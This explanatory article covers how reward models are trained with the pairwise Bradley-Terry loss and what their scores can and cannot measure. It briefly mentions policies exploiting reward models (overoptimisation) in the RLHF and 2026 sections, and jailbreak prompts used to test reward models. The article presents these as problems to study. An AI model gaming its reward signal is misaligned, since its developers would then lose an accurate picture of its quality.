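# Training reward models with the pairwise log-sigmoid loss: what it learns and what it ignores

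## How a reward model is trained on pairs of responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use it as a substitute for human judgement because training a language model by trial and error takes far more judgements than people can supply. They collect a limited number of judgements from people, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score everything else. The human judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The marked response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training adjusts the network until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

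Training a reward model is part of a wider method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2026) textbook of the same name divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling responses from it and rating them with the reward model.

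### Why people compare instead of grading

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using human comparisons of one- to two-second video clips rather than numerical scores. They found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, makes the same point about text. A rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. The rater also doesn't need to be able to write a good answer.

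The drawback is that each label carries very little information. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, one cautious and open about uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. A rater picks the cautious one. The label does not record how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or whether the choice was close.

The labels are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Any method for learning from such labels has to tolerate many contradictions, which is a reason to model the probability of a preference instead of treating each label as certain.

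### From language model to reward model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a much smaller linear layer that has one output. This layer multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started this layer from random weights and attached it to a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries.

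The score comes from the hidden state at the last token, because that is the only position where the network has read the whole response. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier positions, both in training and in use.

Training normally updates the whole network along with the new layer, but it is possible to train far fewer parameters. *OR Else* (2026) kept a one-billion-parameter Llama model frozen and trained only an add-on network of about a million parameters, on 8,000 pairs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a much larger reward model, with 72 billion parameters. It was trained for one pass through the preference data, and the paper reports that longer training gave worse results. Lambert describes a single pass as the most common practice, because reward models overfit easily.

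The network scores the two responses in a pair separately, so a response's score does not depend on what the rater compared it with. Only the loss, the quantity that training minimises, combines the two scores.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item three times as strong as its opponent has a 75% chance of winning.

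A network's raw output can be negative, so it cannot serve as a strength. The usual fix is to let the strength be the exponential of the score. Write s(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(x, A)) / [exp(s(x, A)) + exp(s(x, B))].

Dividing top and bottom by exp(s(x, A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(x, A) − s(x, B)))] = sigmoid(s(x, A) − s(x, B)),

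where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The two scores now appear only through their difference.

In a labelled pair, the quantity of interest is the chosen score minus the rejected score. This is the margin. The model's probability for the label that the rater actually gave is sigmoid(margin). If the labels are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms over all the pairs, and the principle of maximum likelihood is to pick the network weights that make this product as large as possible. A product of thousands of probabilities is awkward to compute with, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best weights where they were. Flipping the sign turns maximising into minimising. Averaged over the pairs, the result is the pairwise loss:

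loss = average of −log sigmoid(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected)).

Some papers write the loss as log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score)). Lambert shows that this is identical to the log-sigmoid form.

Assuming that the pairs are independent can cause overfitting. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 closely related pairs. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, as a single training example.

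Zhao calls the whole procedure "logistic regression on reward differences", and the description is exact. Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome: it takes a weighted sum of some features and passes the sum through a sigmoid. In a reward model the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state h, plus possibly a constant b, so that

margin = (w·h(chosen) + b) − (w·h(rejected) + b) = w·(h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

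With the rest of the network frozen, training the final linear layer is ordinary logistic regression. Each feature vector is the difference between the two responses' hidden states, and every label is "yes". The constant b cancels because it is the same for both responses, so preference data cannot determine it. When training also updates the rest of the network, the features change during training, but the last step is still the same regression.

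### One pair in numbers

Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1. The margin is 2, the model's probability for the label is sigmoid(2) = 0.881, and the loss is −log 0.881 = 0.127, using natural logarithms. If the scores are swapped, the model ranks the pair incorrectly, the margin is −2, the probability is 0.119, and the loss is 2.127. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2 = 0.693. This is a useful baseline for reading a training log, because a reward model with a higher average loss predicts the labels worse than one that gives every response the same score.

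| Margin | Probability of the label | Loss | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | −0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | −0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 |

The last column determines how the scores are updated in training. The derivative of −log sigmoid(margin) with respect to the margin is sigmoid(margin) − 1. It is always negative, so a larger margin means a smaller loss. Because the margin is the chosen score minus the rejected score, the derivative is sigmoid(margin) − 1 with respect to the chosen score and 1 − sigmoid(margin) with respect to the rejected score. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally hard. If the scores were free numbers, a step of size 0.1 on the misranked pair above would take the chosen score from 1 to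 1.088 and the rejected score from 3 to 2.912, and their sum would stay at 4. In a real network both scores depend on the same weights, so the resulting changes in the scores need not be equal and opposite.

Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin get a weight near zero, and pairs that it gets badly wrong get the largest weights, approaching 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the correct formula for this weight but mistakenly describes it as largest for pairs with similar scores. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.881 at a margin of −2. This matters when labels are noisy, because the loss weights a pair that a careless rater labelled the wrong way round as heavily as a bad error by the model. The weight also never reaches zero, however large the margin, which affects how margins grow during training.

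### Adding a constant and multiplying by one

Take any number c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score, so that s′(x, y) = s(x, y) + c(x). Then

s′(x, chosen) − s′(x, rejected) = s(x, chosen) + c(x) − s(x, rejected) − c(x)
= s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected).

Every margin is the same as before. The loss depends on the scores only through the margins, and so do its derivatives with respect to the scores, so neither changes. The ranking of the responses to a given prompt also stays put, because all of them have moved by the same amount. The number c(x) is an offset, and the pairwise loss cannot detect it. Scores of 3 and 1 are equivalent to scores of 103 and 101, and the next prompt can have a completely different offset. (A bonus that depends on the response, say one point for every hundred words, does not cancel.)

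Statisticians have long known a milder version of this. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that the model determines scores only up to an additive constant, which is usually set by a convention such as making the scores sum to zero. A chess league needs only one constant because chains of games connect all the players. Preference data for language models doesn't compare responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own free constant. Whether this does any harm depends on how the scores are used.

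Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but doubles the margins, which changes the loss. For example, two pairs with margins of 2 and −2 have an average loss of 1.127. Doubling the scores raises it to 2.018, and halving them lowers it to 0.813. If the model had ranked both pairs correctly, with margins of 2, doubling the scores would have lowered the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. The scale that fits best therefore depends on how often, and how badly, the model disagrees with the labels.

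### What developers do with the scores

The usual check on a finished reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score (a positive margin). Guessing gives 50%. The InstructGPT researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the preferences of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% on those of the group left out. The small reward model in *OR Else* reached only 60–61%, even on the pairs it had trained on.

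After training, the scores have two main uses. The simpler is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model. The choice depends only on the order of the scores. The offset does not affect this order because all n responses answer the same prompt, and neither does multiplying the scores by a positive number.

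The other use is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward for a response is

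s(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it had at the start of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 148 times as likely to write some response (about e to the power 5) and β is 0.1, the penalty is half a point of score.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model saw in training. It guards against overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. Unlike in best-of-n, the size of the score differences matters here. Training balances the score against the penalty, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

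### Where the method came from

Ernst Zermelo introduced the mathematical model in 1929, using what he called *Spielstärken* ("playing strengths"), and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry put it in its standard form in 1952. Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. They compared the learned rewards to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference in points predicts who will win.

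Their version included an assumption that later loss functions lack, that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. Under that assumption the probability of any label is at least 5%, so one wrong label can add at most −log 0.05, about 3, to the loss, whereas the plain pairwise loss has no such limit.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied this approach to language models. Raters picked the best of four responses, and the loss was the four-way counterpart of the pairwise one. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs, and released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.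 In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general instructions. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), the HH-RLHF work of Bai and colleagues, also from 2022, used the same kind of reward model.

### Where it stands in 2026

Researchers still train and use these models, though no longer everywhere. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 18,891 comparisons of explanations from 1,819 people, trained five small Bradley–Terry networks on them, and used the five together to provide the reward. RLHF is now one stage of training among several. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete recipe from Amazon for turning a raw language model into an assistant, and RLHF is the last of its eight stages. That stage handles open-ended quality, which no automatic test can verify. The team put it last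 because a policy can exploit a preference reward more easily than an automatic test.

Several large developers have moved to generative reward models, which are language models that reason in writing about a response before they judge it. DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models for its hard-to-verify tasks, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). NVIDIA used a Bradley–Terry model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025), then a generative model that compares responses in pairs for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026). Another NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), explains the move by citing recent work which found that generative reward models generalise better and are harder to exploit.

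The size of the advantage is less clear. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports an average of 89.4 on reward-model benchmarks for a system that judges responses against written criteria, and 84.3 for Skywork-Reward-V2, the strongest open model in the comparison that only outputs a score. But the criteria-based system used a model with 235 billion parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 82.6, so model size may account for much of the gap.

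People who train and use Bradley–Terry reward models also disagree about how to interpret the scores. Some take the derivation literally and treat the difference between two scores as a measure of how strongly people prefer one response to the other. Others think only the ranking of the responses is meaningful and the sigmoid is just a convenient way to get it. Still others would supplement comparisons with ratings, because they think developers need to know whether a response is good in itself and can't learn this from comparisons.

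## The view that the scores measure how strongly people prefer

People who read the scores as measurements derive the Bradley–Terry formula, which we have so far assumed, from a theory of how people make mistakes. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things perceives the strength of each with some random error and picks whichever seems stronger at that moment. With one change to the errors, this theory yields the formula exactly.

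### From random errors to the sigmoid

Let u(A) be the utility of response A, meaning how good it really is by the annotator's standards. The annotator perceives u(A) and u(B), each with its own independent error added, and prefers A if its total is larger. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. Thurstone used the Gaussian bell curve. Replacing it with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side, gives the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the derivation.

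A standard Gumbel error is below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Write a for exp(u(A)) and b for exp(u(B)). The perceived value of A is then below x with probability exp(−a e^(−x)), and its density at x is a e^(−x) exp(−a e^(−x)). If A's perceived value is x, A wins when B's is below x, which has probability exp(−b e^(−x)). Multiplying the two and integrating over all x gives

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ a e^(−x) exp(−(a + b) e^(−x)) dx = a/(a + b) = sigmoid(u(A) − u(B)).

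One old argument for Gumbel errors assumes that an impression is built from many small stimuli. The errors are often Gumbel if people respond to the strongest stimulus, and Gaussian if they respond to the average. It is hard to say which describes someone reading two chatbot answers, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well. They differ mainly for lopsided preferences. A 99% preference implies a utility gap 5.4 times that of a 70% preference under Gumbel errors, and 4.4 times under Gaussian ones.

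*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists the more important assumptions: every response has one fixed utility, annotators depart from it only through a personal bias, and the difference between two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. (The difference between two independent Gumbel biases is logistic.) The scores are therefore measured in units of the typical size of these biases. If the biases doubled in size on every pair, the same utility gaps would produce score gaps half as large.

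### Reading strength from disagreement

Suppose that a share p of all judgements on a pair favour A. If the margin in favour of A is m, the expected loss on that pair is

−p log sigmoid(m) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−m).

Its derivative is sigmoid(m) − p, which is zero when sigmoid(m) = p. Solving for m gives the ideal margin, log(p/(1 − p)), also called the log-odds.

| Share preferring A | Ideal margin |
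|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

No annotator states how strong a preference is. The strength comes from the disagreement: when two responses are nearly equal, small errors are enough to reverse the choice, and when they are far apart only a rare large error will do it. For a sense of scale, take the 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's labellers. If all pairs were equally difficult, that figure would mean that each labeller sided with the majority 84% of the time, and the ideal margin would be 1.63. (A unanimous pair has no finite ideal margin, which affects how margins grow in training.)

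If one set of utilities generates many noisy comparisons of each pair, maximum likelihood recovers those utilities up to an added constant. An ordinary election provides less information. As *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out, a ballot does not show whether a voter strongly prefers one candidate or is merely breaking a tie.

The statistical reading also makes testable predictions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the odds of A against C are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, so 84% should prefer A to C. A ranking alone predicts only that most people will prefer A to C.

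### When each pair has only one label

Preference datasets rarely contain many judgements of the same pair. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so there are N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

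Reward models avoid this problem because the same network weights produce every score. Suppose annotators compare a short, correct answer with a padded one in 1,000 different pairs and choose the short answer in 700 of them. If the network represents all these pairs in the same way, it has to give them the same margin, and the total loss is lowest when that margin is 0.85. A thousand single votes on similar pairs therefore produce the same margin as a thousand votes on one pair would. Sports statisticians similarly rate teams that have not played yet by making strength a function of a team's features.

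Sun and colleagues prove that, if each response has a fixed numerical representation, a network's score differences converge to the true utility differences as the number of comparisons grows. The proof requires the true utilities to be a smooth function of the representation, and the guaranteed convergence is very slow when the representation is long. With 1,000 numbers per response and a moderately smooth function, ten times as much data shrinks the main term of the error bound by less than 1%. Real networks may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but the theorem is weak support for trusting score differences learned from datasets of realistic size.

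Pooling similar pairs also changes what the margin means. If everyone would prefer the short answer in those 700 pairs and the padded one in the other 300, the network would still assign a margin of 0.85 to all of them, even though people agree on every pair. The margin reflects how well the network can predict the label from the features it has, not how strongly anyone prefers one answer.

### Cycles and ties

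Some preferences do not fit any set of scores. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of the population ranks three responses A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

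Each of these preferences requires a margin of log 2, or 0.69, so the three margins around the loop would have to add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. But score differences around a loop always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The pairwise loss is lowest when all three responses get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the three probabilities directly.

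The more responses there are, the more room there is for the scores to misfit the preference probabilities. Fang and colleagues note in their survey that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 preference probabilities but only n − 1 independent scores. For the nine responses that an InstructGPT labeller might rank, that is 36 probabilities and eight independent scores.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* why a better network may not help. They split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as if they were the same, as in the example of the short and padded answers. The other comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single set of scores. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because telling more responses apart also exposes more cycles. In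 their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Ties cause a smaller problem. The pairwise loss has no outcome for "equally good", so developers either force a choice, drop the ties or split them. Suppose 49 of 100 people prefer A, 21 prefer B and 30 see no difference. Dropping the ties gives a 70% preference for A and an ideal margin of 0.85. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 64% and a margin of 0.58. A still ranks above B, but the preference appears a third weaker only because the ties were counted differently. Statisticians extended the model in 1967 and 1970 to give ties their own probability, so this problem at least has a known remedy.

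### When annotators want different things

People often disagree because they want different things, but the derivation treats disagreement as error around a shared utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the annotator is and what instructions they were following.

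They prove that in this situation the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average share of the vote across all head-to-head contests. This is because the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero at the minimum, so each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have won more often. The proof assumes that all pairs are equally likely to be compared and that the scores can take any values. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses the second condition, which a real network meets only to the extent that it is flexible enough.

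The Borda count can rank one option above another that most people prefer. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Most people prefer blue to either alternative, but red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest score. The fitted scores put red about 0.31 above blue, which corresponds to a 58% preference for red. Only 40% of people actually prefer red to blue, so the margin misstates the direction of the preference as well as its strength.

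Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a case where some people care much more than others. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developer asks users whether they like responses that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and find the information a slight nuisance. For the rest, it may determine whether they can afford college. Suppose that each user follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with the utilities below.

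| Group | Share of users | Utility gained from the mention | Chance of preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | −1 | 27% |
| Low-income | 20% | +10 | almost 100% |
| All users | 100% | +1.2 on average | 41.5% |

Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, but the ideal margin is log(0.415/0.585) = −0.34, so the reward model learns to give a higher score to the response that leaves it out. If the low-income students gained 1,000 instead of 10, the margin would be the same, because they already all choose the response that mentions the grant. The sigmoid flattens out at the extremes, so averaging people's probabilities is not the same as averaging their utilities.

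Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, identify which response has the higher average utility from comparisons alone, even if the number of comparisons is unlimited. The fit does order responses by average utility if the variation between people is independent and identically distributed across responses. The Pell Grant example violates that condition because the users differ about one kind of content in particular. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that if intense preferences were given full weight, the people with the most extreme preferences would dominate.

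They tested the effect of hidden context on the HH-RLHF dataset, where half the labels mark which response is more helpful and the other half mark which is less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model's single score blended two standards that annotators had applied separately. The harmlessness model's accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, about the same as guessing. As a partial remedy, they trained a model on both halves to predict a range of scores for each response. Using the bottom of that range reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary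 combined model.

### When annotators miss what matters

Even people with identical values can produce misleading margins if some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = default + attention × considered difference.

The considered difference is how much more the annotator would value one response than the other after taking in everything relevant. Attention is a multiplier that can vary from pair to pair. The default covers influences such as the order or format of the responses.

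A 50–50 split may mean that the responses are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that hardly anyone spots. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Under the statistical reading, both are a small difference in utility. That is worrying for safety, because an important flaw may be the one that a fluent answer hides.

If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, it changes only the scale of the scores, but if attention varies, there may be no scores that reproduce all the probabilities. Xing proves that such scores exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. The Condorcet example violates this condition, but so can data in which the majority is right about every pair.

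Take three responses with considered values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Attention is 0.4 when people compare A with B, 0.2 for A with C, and 2 for B with C. Multiplying attention by the difference in value gives log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2, so 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. No scores fit these log-odds exactly, because score differences from A to B to C and back to A must sum to zero, and these log-odds sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. With the three pairs sampled equally often, the best fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. It ranks B first, even though A is better and a majority prefers A in both of its comparisons. B ranks first because it has the higher Borda count, since its 88% win rate against C gives it more total wins than A gets from two 60% majorities.

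Passing the cycle test would not prove that the scores measure value either. If annotators give every response in a familiar format the same bonus, the bonus becomes part of those responses' scores, and the log-odds around a cycle still add up to zero.

Xing looked for cyclic preferences in real votes from Chatbot Arena, keeping 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models after dropping ties and rarely compared pairs. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true (p = 0.008). Counting the ties, which were 31% of votes, as half-wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. The votes also mix many prompts and people, so inattention need not be the cause of the cycles. The misfit is small, with a loss of about 0.0013 bits per comparison after correcting for sampling noise, roughly a sixtieth of the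 loss in the Condorcet example. Because this tests scores for whole models, it could miss large errors on particular responses.

More such labels would not distinguish a pair that is close in value from one whose difference people often miss, because the labels depend only on the product of attention and value. Other measurements might help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits). The time taken to choose gave 0.035 bits, with average times falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Annotation platforms could easily record response times, although nobody knows how well the result applies to long texts. Asking people for graded labels is more direct.

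### A wrong model can still be a useful summary

Defenders of the statistical reading can concede most of this, because a model can be useful even if its assumptions are false. Based on how developers collect labels, Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one annotator judges each possible pair of responses to a prompt. They prove that the fit then ranks a response first if it beats all the others, and reproduces the full ranking if the labels form a consistent one. This supports using the scores to rank responses, but not to measure how strongly people prefer them, because with one vote per pair every preference is either 100% or 0%, and there is no disagreement from which to estimate strength.

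*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) defends RLHF by its results, finding that differences in users' preferences do not usually ruin the method. If the responses in the training data follow the same distribution as those of the language model before RLHF, the resulting policy can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is better evidence for using the scores than for interpreting them as measures of preference strength, because a policy can do well on average even if many individual margins measure strength poorly.

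The most general defence does not need a theory of errors. Many sets of preference probabilities would give each response the number of wins it actually had. Hamilton and colleagues show that, of these, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have maximum entropy, which roughly means that they add the fewest further assumptions. R. Duncan Luce, whose work on choice gave the model one of its standard justifications, doubted that maximum entropy was a suitable principle for human choices. But if one accepts it, the scores are a sensible summary of win records even when people are inattentive, disagree about values or have cyclic preferences. A high score then means only that a response tends to win comparisons, and how much anyone cares about the result remains unknown.

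## The view that only the ranking of responses matters

A developer choosing among ten answers to one prompt only has to find the best one and doesn't need accurate win probabilities. In a plain-language summary of their work, Sun, Shen and Ton conclude that the Bradley–Terry model captures more detail than the task requires. On this view, a margin needs the right sign but doesn't have to measure the strength of a preference.

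### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues start from ordinary classification. Neural classifiers are often overconfident, and people use them anyway because their answers are accurate. In the same way, a reward model could get the preference probabilities wrong and still be useful. If r is the true reward and s the learned score, all they ask is that

(s(A) − s(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0

for any two responses A and B with different true rewards. The learned score is then a strictly increasing function of the true reward, also called a monotonic transformation of it. If the true rewards of three responses are 0, 1 and 2, learned scores of 0, 1 and 10 are just as good.

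The true order of two responses can't be observed, so Sun and colleagues define order consistency as the probability that the model's ordering of a pair matches the annotator's label. On test pairs, this is pairwise accuracy. They assume that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is wider. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this assumption. Even under the more general assumption, the true order is the best guess for every pair, so no other ordering can match more labels on average.

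Their formal guarantee is less useful because it needs almost perfect labels. Even if annotators are right at least 97% of the time on every pair and the model matches 99.5% of labels, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders at least 70% of pairs correctly. InstructGPT's labellers sided with the majority about 84% of the time, by the rough estimate given earlier, so the theorem would not apply to them.

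### Replacing the pairwise loss with a classifier

If order is all that matters, there are other ways to learn it. Sun and colleagues split up the pairs, label every chosen response "good" and every rejected one "bad", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. With the standard logarithmic loss, each pair contributes

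−log sigmoid(s(chosen)) − log sigmoid(−s(rejected)).

A classifier that gets both labels right, with a positive score for the chosen response and a negative one for the rejected response, also gets the order right, but scores can be in the right order without both labels being right. For example, scores of 3 and 1 are in the right order and have a pairwise loss of 0.127, but their classification loss is 1.36 because the rejected response has a positive score. Subtracting 2 from both scores reduces the classification loss to 0.63 but doesn't change the pairwise loss, because only the classification loss depends on an offset shared by both scores.

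The classifier estimates how often a response beats a typical opponent. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and all responses to a prompt face the same mix of opponents, ranking by this win rate gives the true order. Otherwise, this ranking can fail in the same way as the pairwise loss. In Xing's example of uneven attention, the majority was right about every pair, but the second-best response had the highest average win rate. The classifier would also rank that response first, even though the true order matches more labels.

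The practical advantage of training on single responses is that it works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including ones built from decision trees. The pairwise loss needs a model that can score two responses with the same weights and learn from the difference, which in these experiments meant a neural network.

### Twelve thousand simulated runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They generated responses with three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and a fine-tuned version of each, using prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. Simulated annotators, rather than people, labelled the responses. The researchers treated "golden" scores from an existing reward model as the truth, and the simulated annotators made more mistakes when two scores were close. The share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 38% across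 six noise levels.

The learned reward models were small. Each used either a three-layer network or, for the classifier only, decision trees to score a fixed numerical representation of the text produced by Gemma 2B. Training sets ranged from 5,000 to 40,000 labelled pairs. To test a reward model, the researchers generated 500 responses to each test prompt, kept the one the model scored highest and measured how much this improved the golden score.

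The classifiers generally did better and lost less performance as the labels got noisier, but the pairwise loss did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The size of the overall advantage is less clear, because the paper says classifiers outperform Bradley–Terry models, while the researchers' summary calls the two "comparable" in most experiments.

This result is slightly odd because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The pairwise loss was fitting the correct model of the labels, yet it still tended to do worse than the classifiers when the labels were noisy. The classifiers' advantage therefore can't come from avoiding a false assumption about how people choose. It probably has to do with how small models handle limited, noisy data, and it may not carry over to a large language model trained end to end.

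The experiments also can't show whether the size of score gaps matters, because best-of-500 selection depends only on which response scores highest. Sun and colleagues chose this test partly because running reinforcement learning for every configuration would have taken too much computation.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

The argument for order consistency doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. An annotator could compare an answer about tax with one about cooking and mark the more helpful one. Sun and colleagues compare standard preference data to football leagues in which players only face others from their own city. The results rank the players within each city but reveal little about how the cities compare.

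They also expect comparisons across prompts to produce more accurate labels. Two random answers to one prompt are often similar in quality, and annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. In one worked example where quality follows a bell curve, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread of quality raises this to 77.8%. Mixing prompts also tends to widen the differences in quality.

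In the experiments, labels on mixed prompts produced better reward models than the same number of labels on matched prompts. The benefit depended on how different the matched responses were. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on matched prompts often produced reward models that were no help, and mixing prompts improved them substantially. Mixing prompts made little difference when they paired the best response with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs differed about as little as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference data may well have this problem.

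The task is easier in the simulation than it would be for people, though, because the golden model scores every response on one scale and the simulated annotators only compare the scores. A person would have to decide what it means for a tax answer to be more helpful than a recipe, and might favor answers to easy questions.

### Judging best-of-n by its win rate

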